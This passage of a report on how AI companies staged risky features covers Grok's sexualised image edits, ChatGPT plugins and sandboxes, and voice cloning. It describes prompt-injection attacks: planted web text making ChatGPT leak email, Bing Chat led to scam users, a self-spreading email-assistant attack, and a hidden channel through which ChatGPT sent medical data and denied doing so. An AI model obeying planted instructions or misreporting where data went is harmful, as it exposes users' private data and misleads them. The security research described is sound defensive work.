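All four used AI models to classify the images, and people checked some of the results. The Center's total was the most widely reported. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised, and that the Center multiplied that share by the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period to get about three million. Because swimwear qualified, that total includes mild pictures as well as degrading ones. None of the three counts from the first weeks established that everyone shown was real or had not consented.

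The Center also estimated that Grok had made 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days. It scaled up from 101 such images in its sample, so from sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes in judging age would add to that uncertainty.

The detection company Copyleaks produced a much lower estimate, roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, Indicator reported. The Center's total works out at 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Copyleaks called its number conservative and based it on the stream of images it had observed, whereas the Center scaled its sample up to everything Grok posted over the whole period.

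### What xAI changed

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on its network to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Fontana and colleagues discuss one audit's argument that the paywall made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

The following week, X barred all users, including paying ones, from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X also promised to block users from generating such pictures wherever they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Indicator noted that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds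 child abuse images online, had already reported that people used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok produced abusive images on X afterwards. They gathered about two million public conversations with Grok, kept the 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image they could still retrieve, and had an AI model flag likely abuse. A human reviewer checked all 2,643 flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526 as abuse. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented, so the researchers put the rate at 2.94% to 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations.

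The table's 65% and 3% figures can't be used to measure a decline, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and have no data from before the restrictions. Their result is still bad for X, because every confirmed case was, or came close to, something X's January rules were meant to stop. Many of the requests looked harmless individually, such as an open button, a sheer fabric or a different pose, but 75% of the conversations combined two or more types of change. A filter that looks for nudity or explicit words will miss many of these cases.

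The same data suggest an easier remedy. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases. Since all the cases happened in public, X could have found those nine accounts and closed them.

### How regulators responded

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by late January, and several countries blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates.

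These inquiries moved far more slowly than the images had spread. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against intimate deepfakes. In mid-October, it was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation.

Researchers also had trouble getting evidence. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data in late 2025 under the Digital Services Act, but X refused, so they set up accounts to collect public posts. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, from researching the same kind of abuse. Marsh adds that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, since accounts there also advertise other tools for undressing people.

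The European Union then banned "nudification" apps, AI tools that make fake nude or sexual pictures of real people, from 2 December 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the ban is part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act, which took effect in July and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones, and argues that the Digital Services Act should already have helped prevent the scandal. A ban may not be enough. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making such images, which found that a new American law did not suppress activity there. Such forums are probably the hardest to deter, though, and a company with customers and revenue in Europe has more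 to lose.

### Did the harm come from making images or from editing photographs?

The risk to private individuals comes mostly from systems that can use real people's photographs. A system that works from text alone can produce a recognisable likeness only of people who appear often enough in its training data, in practice famous people. Once it accepts a photo, it can depict anyone. Only 6% of the images Bouchaud collected from X showed identifiable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Fontana and colleagues estimated that private individuals made up 23% of targets after the restrictions, but their classifier got people's public roles right only about half the time.

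Stable Diffusion's history fits this too, since the makers of the 35,000 deepfake variants also needed pictures of the person they wanted to depict.

Text-only generation also caused problems, including stereotyped pictures and fakes of celebrities. But letting users edit photos of real people doesn't by itself lead to mass abuse. DALL·E allowed it from September 2022, and nobody has documented a comparable wave of abuse. OpenAI banned sexual content, had spent months working on its filters, and returned each picture privately to the person who asked for it. xAI permitted sexual content, filtered weakly and published the result under the victim's own post. Bouchaud found that 95% of mentions of Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. Musk's post on 31 December then showed a very large audience what the tool could do. Because the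 two releases differed in so many ways, it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed.

Delay helped at OpenAI, assuming the filters improved between July and September 2022. But xAI released its editing feature more than three years after OpenAI's, when the danger was well known, and the extra time didn't help because xAI had not used it to build adequate safeguards.

A lasting restriction on sexualised edits of real people would probably have prevented most of what happened on X in January. Some abusers would have switched to other free tools, which were easy to find. But Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites devoted to sexual fakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok posted well over a million sexualised images in nine days. Although videos and images are not directly comparable, a gap that wide suggests that most of the people who used Grok this way had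 never used the specialist tools.

Such a restriction would have had little effect on honest users like OpenAI's surgeon and filmmakers, who needed to edit faces but not to undress anyone. It is difficult to enforce with filters because individual requests can look innocent. X could have added a cruder rule that needs no judgement about content, such as letting only the person who posted a photo ask Grok to change it. Other people could still have saved the photo and uploaded it again, but they could not have changed it in one step.

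None of this applies to Stable Diffusion, which could not be lastingly restricted after its public release on 22 August 2022. The websites that host modified versions have most of the remaining control. In May 2025 Civitai, which hosted most of the deepfake variants in the 2025 count, banned content depicting real people. 404 Media described the ban in a headline as a "major blow" to the makers of nonconsensual AI pornography.

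## Code execution and web browsing in ChatGPT, 2023

Until March 2023, ChatGPT could only write text. Users had to run any program it wrote somewhere else, and it had no information about events after its training data ended. On 23 March OpenAI announced plugins, tools that let the model look up current information, run code or use another company's service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that access began with a small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waiting list.

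Code Interpreter, one of two plugins that OpenAI ran itself, let the model write and run Python programs, using files the user had uploaded. People could use it to analyse data, solve maths problems or convert files between formats. The code ran in a sandbox behind a firewall, with temporary storage and no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that these restrictions made the tool less useful, but called them "the right initial tradeoff".

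The other plugin was a web browser that searched with Microsoft's Bing and opened pages. It could make only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to retrieve a page. OpenAI ruled out submitting forms, which is usually necessary to buy a ticket or post a comment, because such operations create more security and safety problems.

OpenAI had restricted an earlier model in much the same way. *WebGPT* (2021), the company's paper on a system that answered questions by searching the web, noted that a model able to submit forms could, for example, edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. The researchers thought the risk was very low because WebGPT could only run searches and follow existing links. They also argued that as models become more capable, developers should have stronger evidence of safety before giving them access to the web.

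### Keeping private files away from the web

To steal a user's data, an attacker needs both access to it and a way to send it out, and Code Interpreter and the browser were each meant to provide only one of these. If a manager uploads a spreadsheet of salaries to Code Interpreter and asks for a chart, the model can read every row, and an instruction hidden in the file might cause it to write harmful code, but the firewall stops that code from sending the salaries anywhere. In another conversation, the browser might open a page with a planted instruction to send out the user's files. The model may try to comply, but the browser can't run code and has no access to the spreadsheet.

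The protection depended on keeping the tools apart, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* listed browsing and Code Interpreter as separate experimental models in March 2023. The protection also depended on what users typed, since someone who pasted a private letter into a browsing conversation gave private data to a model connected to the web.

### How a read-only browser can leak data

OpenAI wrote at launch that allowing only GET requests "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some risks. One remaining risk is that a web address can itself carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an address on an attacker's website with private information added to the end. If planted text gets the model to open that address, the attacker can read that information in the website's logs. The user may not notice, because the model can load an image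 or preview a link in the background.

OpenAI added defences gradually. In December 2023 it began checking whether an image's address was safe before ChatGPT displayed the image. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed this partial fix but found it "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked outside images altogether.

By January 2026 OpenAI had a broader rule. ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if an independent web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the model has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI rejected a list of trusted websites, partly because attackers can exploit trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. The rule resembles WebGPT's restriction to existing links. It protects against leaks through the address, but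 OpenAI cautions that the page may still contain misleading or harmful instructions.

### Plugins that could act

ChatGPT gained the ability to read web pages and to act through other services at the same time, because OpenAI launched its browser and third-party plugins on the same day. OpenAI released agents that click and buy much later. The first twelve plugin partners included the travel company Expedia, the grocery service Instacart, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and Zapier, which connects different apps. OpenAI expected plugins to help users with tasks such as booking flights and ordering food.

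Before launch, OpenAI asked its own staff and outside experts to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming. They found that, without safeguards, plugins could mount advanced prompt injection attacks, send spam and scam emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI used the findings to restrict risky behaviour and show users more clearly when a plugin was working, and cited them as a reason for releasing plugins gradually.

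OpenAI called third-party plugins a "safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world". The description has some merit, because a plugin offers only the operations its developer has chosen, and users decide which plugins to switch on. That is much narrower access than a browser that can submit any form on any website. But a user could switch on several plugins at once, and together they could do things that none could do alone.

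In May 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger planted instructions on a web page and had ChatGPT open it with a third-party browsing plugin. ChatGPT then used the Zapier plugin to read his latest email and the browsing plugin to send a short summary to a web address he controlled, all without asking for permission. He describes the demonstration in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

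In this attack, ChatGPT only read a page, read a message and opened an address. A rule that let it read but not make purchases, submit forms or send email would not have stopped it. The danger came from combining a stranger's text, private data and an outside connection in one conversation. OpenAI had avoided that combination with its own two tools.

Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that planted text could not complete for the user. Rehberger also wanted OpenAI to stop one plugin from triggering another by default, because otherwise every developer had to find and fix the problem separately. ChatGPT's customised chatbots, which came later, can call outside services, but users first see what data will be sent and where, and can refuse.

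Rehberger demonstrated his attack on his own data, and few people may have been exposed to anything similar. In June, the programmer Willison (2023) noted that Sam Altman had said plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them. Willison used browsing and Code Interpreter every day but had found no third-party plugin worth keeping.

### From the waiting list to free accounts

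According to Techzine, in May 2023 OpenAI set out three steps for releasing new ChatGPT features: an alpha test with selected users, a beta for anyone who opted in, and a final release to everyone. The table shows when OpenAI began each rollout. ChatGPT Plus was its paid subscription.

| Who had access | OpenAI's browser | Code Interpreter | Third-party services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 23 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 |
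| All Plus subscribers | 12 May 2023 | 6 July 2023 | 12 May 2023 |
| Free users | May 2024 | May 2024 | May 2024, through GPTs |

GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT, some of which can call outside services. OpenAI began giving free users all three kinds of tool on 13 May 2024, with usage limits. *OpenAI makes ChatGPT-4o's advanced tools available to users in free tier* (Shivam, 2024) reports that all free users had access by 30 May.

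The order in which Plus subscribers got these tools is hard to explain by risk. They got more than 70 third-party plugins, including some that could act on outside services, eight weeks before they got Code Interpreter, which had no internet access. OpenAI gave no reason for the gap in its release notes. Code Interpreter may have needed more computing capacity or more development work.

On 3 July 2023, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's browsing tool because it could "occasionally display content in ways we don't want", and said it wanted to "do right by content owners". Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw* reported that ChatGPT might supply the full text of a web page if a user asked for it, and that some users had found this got them past news sites' paywalls.

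Microsoft's head of Bing wrote on Twitter that Bing Chat could already keep paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had marked it, and offered to alert OpenAI, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* (2023). OpenAI's browser used Bing's search service and relied on Microsoft's filters for unreliable or offensive pages, but evidently lacked a similar protection for paywalled text.

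OpenAI suspended browsing for twelve weeks to protect publishers, because people were using it to read their articles for free. It restored the feature to Plus subscribers on 27 September and took it out of beta on 17 October. The release notes record no similar pause for third-party plugins after Rehberger demonstrated an attack that exposed private email. OpenAI may have judged that Zapier's fix was enough, or that misuse already happening was more urgent than an attack that had only been demonstrated.

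### Bing Chat reached the public faster

On 7 February 2023, six weeks before OpenAI announced plugins, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that used an OpenAI model to search the web and cite what it found. Microsoft (2023) called the launch a limited preview. Anyone could try sample queries and join a waiting list, and the company planned to admit millions of people within weeks. Like OpenAI, it said it needed feedback from real use to improve its models.

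Bing Chat soon alarmed some users with hostile and unsettling answers, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The wide release had revealed a fault in the product's ordinary behaviour, with no attacker involved, and users encountered it before Microsoft had fixed it.

Bing Chat also gave researchers an early chance to test prompt injection on a popular product. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) used a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser that let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. They hid instructions in pages on their own computers, where the public would not come across them. The instructions made Bing Chat try to scam users. In one test, it coaxed a user posing as a journalist into giving a name, then urged the user to follow a link. In another, it told the user they had won an Amazon gift card and needed to verify an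 account to claim it.

The researchers gave the model only a goal, and it produced persuasion techniques without further instructions. They also found that Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a known jailbreak, but accepted similar text from a web page. Microsoft had apparently built the filter to catch misbehaving users and had not applied it to web pages written by third parties.

Bing Chat had no access to private email or files, so these attacks could steal only what users told it. An attacker could do much more with a better-connected system. In the same paper, Greshake and colleagues built a mock email assistant that could read messages, look up contacts and send replies. A message containing planted instructions made the assistant forward those instructions to other people, so the attack could spread from one assistant to the next. The assistant was not connected to real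 accounts, so it sent no real messages.

In May 2023 Microsoft dropped the waiting list and opened Bing Chat to anyone with a Microsoft account. By then, people had held more than half a billion chats with it in 90 days. The company announced only then that it would soon add third-party plug-ins for tasks such as booking a table. Microsoft released its chatbot to the public much faster than OpenAI released its tools, but it kept more closely to releasing features that read information before features that take actions.

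### Leaks from the offline sandbox

OpenAI kept Code Interpreter disconnected from the internet long after 2023, but gradually gave ChatGPT other ways to connect code to it. Willison found that, by December 2024, programs run in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, could fetch data from outside services, while Code Interpreter still could not.

In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (January 2026) found that ChatGPT's sandbox could now bring in outside software and files, even on free accounts. The sandbox still blocked direct requests to the internet, but it could install extra software through an OpenAI server, and ChatGPT could download files from the web into it. Private files could now be in the same sandbox as material from strangers, so safety depended more on controlling what left it. ChatGPT refused to download from an address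 that had not already appeared in the conversation. A separate browsing tool accepted a simple address that Willison had made up, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained his earlier prompts. He thought the design was probably safe but wanted an experienced security researcher to test it more thoroughly.

The security company Check Point had meanwhile found another way to get data out of the sandbox. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, published on 30 March 2026, explains that OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections, but the sandbox could still look up the internet addresses of websites, as computers do before connecting. The researchers found that they could hide data in these lookups, and that a prompt was enough to open the channel.

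To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers built a GPT that posed as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded lab results and asked for help understanding them. The GPT answered normally while sending the patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server. ChatGPT showed no warning, and when the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. The researchers could also use the same channel to run their own commands inside the sandbox, where ChatGPT's safety checks did not apply.

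An attacker would have had to get someone to open a malicious GPT or paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps one advertised as a productivity tip. When Check Point reported the flaw, OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. But any victims would have seen nothing unusual, so they would have had little reason to complain.

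In September, Check Point Research (2026) disclosed a second flaw, this one between different users' sandboxes. A planted instruction could make a victim's ChatGPT session carry out a hidden task with the permissions it already had and pass the results to the attacker's session. The researchers demonstrated this by retrieving data from a connected Gmail account, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026). TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* also describes the researchers' findings, though its headline suggests actual snooping, and reports that OpenAI closed the channel.

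OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) traces the second flaw to a shared internal service that delivered software packages to the sandboxes. The isolated sandboxes all used this service, which was enough to create a risk even without giving code open access to the internet. An attacker could also do more harm than in 2023, because a ChatGPT session might now have access to the user's email as well as an uploaded file.

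OpenAI has since offered some customers code execution with internet access, both in its coding agent, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work, a product for longer tasks that it announced on 9 July 2026. ChatGPT Work is available only to people who pay at least $20 a month, according to news.baeke.info (2026), which summarised Willison's tests. In late August, the sandbox in ordinary ChatGPT still blocked outside connections, more than three years after OpenAI described the lack of internet access as an initial tradeoff.

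## Voice: preset speakers before voice cloning

OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that copies voices, in late 2022 and later used it for ChatGPT's first voices. It still lets only selected organisations copy other people's voices, a restriction that has lasted about as long as OpenAI has kept ChatGPT's ordinary sandbox offline.

### How Voice Engine copies a speaker

OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings of speech paired with transcripts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most likely make for a given text, accounting for differences in voice, accent and style. To produce new speech, it needs a text and a 15-second sample of the speaker. It then uses a process called diffusion, starting with random noise and removing it step by step until the result closely matches how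 that speaker would say the words.

OpenAI's voice model can imitate a new speaker without retraining. OpenAI made the six preset voices it sold to developers from 15-second recordings of professional actors, so each preset is a clone of an actor who had agreed to it. To offer cloning with the same model, OpenAI only has to let customers supply their own samples.

### Presets for the public, cloning for partners

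OpenAI began casting actors in May 2023 and started showing its voice technology to senior policymakers that summer. In September it gave paying ChatGPT users a choice of five preset voices. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) said that people could use such realistic speech to impersonate public figures or commit fraud, so the company was limiting the technology to voice chat. OpenAI released the six presets for developers in November.

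A few companies got access to voice cloning almost as early as the public got preset voices. When ChatGPT's voices launched, Spotify was already using the technology in a pilot to translate podcasts into other languages in the hosts' own voices. OpenAI began private tests with other partners late that year.

Preset voices still led to a dispute over likeness. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of its original five voices, after the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actor and was not meant to imitate Johansson. Presets prevent users from copying a private person's voice, but a company can still choose a voice that resembles a famous person's.

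### The preview of March 2024

OpenAI had intended to let more developers clone voices in early 2024. It told reporters in March that it would admit up to 100 through an application process, then cut the number to about ten. A spokesperson attributed the change to feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch on 7 March under the name Custom Voices, had set prices, and wanted developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways.

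On 29 March 2024 OpenAI published *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, which described a small preview of voice cloning and said there would be no wide release for the time being. The company wrote that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, "especially top of mind in an election year". Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice. But the election can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI kept the restriction long after November 2024.

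The partners used cloning in ways that would be hard to object to. Livox, which makes communication apps for people with disabilities, used Voice Engine to give people who cannot speak a voice that doesn't sound robotic. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, used Voice Engine to translate people's speech into other languages in their own voices.

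Partners had to obtain the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also monitored how partners used the system and put an inaudible watermark in the audio so that it could trace a recording back to its model.

OpenAI also thought any broad release of voice cloning should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block clones that sounded too much like prominent people.

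### A model that could copy its user by accident

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's next voice mode, made presets harder to enforce. Voice Engine copies the voice in whichever sample it receives, so OpenAI could control cloning by controlling the samples. GPT-4o processes and produces speech within a single neural network, so every conversation gives it a sample of the user's voice. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases in testing when the model imitated the voice of the person talking to it. In one case, it abruptly said "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's.

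OpenAI trained GPT-4o to answer in the preset voices and added a separate classifier to check its speech. The classifier compares the voice with the chosen preset as the model speaks, and the system stops the response if they don't match. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false, so it would sometimes interrupt a harmless conversation. OpenAI considered the remaining risk minimal.

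The problem seems to have become easier since. Testers tried impersonation on versions of GPT-Live, OpenAI's July 2026 voice models, without the surrounding filters. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists voice cloning among the areas where the models followed policy by default, and OpenAI focused instead on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

### Custom Voices for selected customers

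In March 2025 OpenAI released a speech model that developers could tell how to speak, such as like a sympathetic customer service agent, but only in preset voices. *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (OpenAI, 2025) mentioned that the company was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices. That December OpenAI announced "broader access" to Custom Voices. Salama (2025) wrote in *Updates for developers building with voice* that the company was limiting the feature to "eligible customers" to ensure safe use, and told interested developers to contact OpenAI's sales team.

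OpenAI's 2024 preview had featured patients, schoolchildren and health workers, but by then Salama was describing companies that wanted a distinctive brand voice for customer support. Vetting through a sales team may well reduce misuse, but it favours large customers. Salama did not publish the eligibility criteria, so it is hard to tell how much of the selection is based on safety.

GPT-Live did not change this. ChatGPT users choose from nine preset voices, and when developers got access in September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) again directed anyone wanting a custom voice to the sales team. An approved customer must upload two recordings by the same person, a sample of up to 60 seconds and a statement of consent. OpenAI supplies the exact wording in 16 languages and rejects any departure from it. This is the speaker check OpenAI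 recommended in 2024. OpenAI's instructions to developers do not mention a no-go list.

In October 2026 OpenAI let all its API customers create new voices from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent and a mid-range pitch. This needs no recording or consent, and it is much less risky than cloning because a description can't reproduce a particular private person's voice with any precision. Someone might still try to describe a celebrity, but OpenAI's rules prohibit asking for a named person, a public figure or a fictional character.

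On 2 November, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), all organisations using its API could have GPT-Live place phone calls. Limits on voice cloning do little to prevent one obvious misuse of this feature, in which a caller pretends to work for a bank, because a preset voice can sound like a plausible bank employee.

### ElevenLabs opened cloning to everyone

ElevenLabs, a speech synthesis start-up, released voice cloning to the public first and added restrictions after people abused it. In January 2023, users of the forum 4chan used its openly available test version to clone celebrities' voices. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 508* collects reports of the cloned voices of Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*, David Attenborough making racist remarks, and Joe Rogan and others delivering racist, transphobic and violent messages. ElevenLabs said that people were overwhelmingly using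 its technology well but that it was also seeing "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", and it then introduced safeguards.

By January 2024, anyone who wanted to clone a voice had to pay by credit card. This requirement did not prevent the fake Biden call, which reached thousands of voters just before New Hampshire's presidential primary and urged them to save their votes for November. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in Bloomberg that the security company Pindrop had traced the audio to ElevenLabs' technology. ElevenLabs then identified and suspended the account, according to a person familiar with the matter.

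ElevenLabs also offered a public tool for recognising its own audio. When Murphy and colleagues ran a recording of the call through it, the tool gave only a 2% likelihood that the voice was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. After Pindrop's researchers removed the silence and background noise, it reported an 84% match. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum explained that the tool needed the original file. People who receive a suspicious call have only the phone audio, so the tool worked less well for them.

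ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, told Bloomberg that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive and that five of its 40 staff worked on content moderation. The company had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous twelve months. If the remaining 1% of uses accounted for 1% of the audio, that would be more than a year of continuous speech, enough to keep all five moderators listening full time.

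After the Biden call, ElevenLabs introduced a list of "no-go voices" to stop users from cloning political candidates. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes how the outlet's reporters got around it and cloned Biden, as well as celebrities such as Taylor Swift. They needed about a minute of audio and an account with an introductory price of $1 a month. OpenAI proposed the same kind of list for any broad release. This test suggests that such a list would be weak protection on its own, and it wouldn't protect people who aren't famous.

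ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) calls 2026 one of the first election years in which natural-sounding voice AI is widely available. The company promotes the technology for reading official information to people who are blind or struggle with written text, and acknowledges that others could use it to deceive voters.

### xAI's spoken passphrase

Other start-ups were selling voice cloning before OpenAI announced its preview (Fortune, 2024). By 2026 xAI, a frontier lab, was selling it too. Its customers can create up to 30 cloned voices for free, each from a recording of up to two minutes. According to the feature's documentation, *Custom Voices*, xAI offers it only in the United States, excluding Illinois. Illinois has a strict law on collecting voiceprints and other biometric data, though xAI does not give that as the reason.

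xAI checks the speaker before it creates the clone. The user reads a passphrase aloud, the system verifies the words in real time, and it then compares that voice with the voice in the sample. The Decoder reports xAI's claim that this makes it impossible to clone an existing recording or another person's voice. "Impossible" is probably too strong, since an attacker could try playing synthetic speech from another service into the microphone. Even so, xAI has taken much more care here than it did with Grok's image editing, where almost every control came after the harm.

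The check may not cover every customer. Enterprise customers can create voices by sending xAI an audio file, and the documentation lists no other requirement. xAI seems to rely instead on knowing who these customers are.

| Service | Who could clone a voice | Recording needed | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2024 | About ten chosen developers | 15 seconds | Contract requiring the speaker's consent |
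| ElevenLabs, after the Biden call | Anyone paying $1 a month | About a minute | Block on certain politicians |
| xAI, October 2026 | Customers in the US outside Illinois | Up to 2 minutes | Live passphrase matched to the sample |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Customers approved through sales | Up to 60 seconds | Recorded consent matched to the sample |

### Did the delay serve OpenAI's four goals?

OpenAI hoped its preview would encourage banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, governments and others to explore policies protecting people's voices, the public to learn what AI could fake, and developers to adopt ways to trace where a recording came from.

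In July 2025, sixteen months after the preview, Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint, and called this crazy. OpenAI reported no progress on this in its announcements about custom voices in December 2025 and September 2026.

Some legal protection arrived before the preview, so the preview could not have caused it. In February 2024, less than three weeks after the Biden call, the US communications regulator ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. Tennessee enacted a law protecting people's voices eight days before OpenAI's announcement. The private briefings OpenAI had given since mid-2023 may have helped, but OpenAI does not name any resulting policy in its account of them.

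The preview's effect on public education is harder to judge. It attracted press coverage around the world, which presumably taught some people that 15 seconds of speech is enough to copy a voice. The public still needs this education. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a voice expert's advice that every family should agree on a safe word.

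OpenAI has made the most visible progress on tracing audio, at least for its own products. On 31 July 2026 it began adding SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to supported GPT-Live audio, and its public verification tool began recognising the watermark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) records that this came three weeks after the models reached ChatGPT users but before developers got them. The tool can identify OpenAI's audio but can't show that an unmarked recording is genuine, because a scammer can use another company's model.

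OpenAI also probably did not need a delay to do any of this. It could have briefed policymakers, published demonstrations and developed watermarks while selling the product. A delay helps banks and the public only if it gives them time to prepare before cloning becomes available, and ElevenLabs had already made it available in January 2023, eight months before ChatGPT had a voice.

### What one company's restraint could prevent

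OpenAI's limits made its own system hard to misuse. The public could not upload a politician's speech or a relative's voicemail, and if a partner had broken the rules, OpenAI would have had only about ten companies to investigate. The limits could not have prevented the celebrity clones or the Biden call, which people made with another company's product before the preview began.

Cutting the preview from 100 developers to ten probably prevented little misuse, since the 100 would also have been chosen for responsible uses. Keeping cloning out of ChatGPT probably mattered more, because more than 150 million people a week now use its voice and dictation features. Grok's image editor showed how much abuse can follow when a popular service makes a specialist tool easy to use. BGR argued that ordinary users would abuse voice cloning in the same way, for instance by faking a recording of a friend.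 OpenAI may therefore have prevented much casual harassment. It is less likely to have stopped organised fraud, because criminals can easily use another service for about a dollar. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) cites more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI, but that total doesn't measure how many scams OpenAI prevented by staying out of the market.

ElevenLabs' experience is also a poor guide to what would have happened if OpenAI had released voice cloning with good safeguards. ElevenLabs began with few controls, and neither requiring a credit card nor blocking certain politicians' voices establishes that a speaker has agreed to be cloned. A recording of the speaker giving consent, matched to the voice being cloned, is stronger evidence. A forger could still use a clone made on a less careful service to read the consent statement, but someone who already has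 such a clone has little reason to make another.

A restriction shared by every provider might have worked much better than OpenAI's did alone. The 4chan users abused a tool that was new, public and easy to use, and many of them would probably not have bothered if cloning had required an application and a contract. More determined people had alternatives. For example, whoever was behind the Biden call could have hired an impressionist. A shared restriction would also have to cover developers who publish their models' weights, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion.

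Providers would find it easier to agree to check consent than to withhold cloning altogether, since most paying customers can easily record a sentence giving consent. But some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice can't record one. The young patient in Rhode Island who got her voice back from an old video from school might not have been able to read OpenAI's consent statement aloud.

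## Coding agents: offline first, internet access later

OpenAI launched a cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, on 16 May 2025 with no internet access while the agent worked. It let users switch access on eighteen days later, on 3 June, whereas it has withheld voice cloning from ordinary users for years.

A coding agent works on a whole software project, whereas Code Interpreter typically ran a short program to answer one question. The user describes a bug or a new feature to Codex and can then do something else. The agent reads and edits the project's files, runs the project's tests, and tries again until they pass. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) put a typical task at 1 to 30 minutes. Users could start up to 60 tasks an hour, according to Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex*, a launch-day interview with two members of the Codex team. When the agent finishes, the user reviews its changes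 and decides whether to add them to the project.

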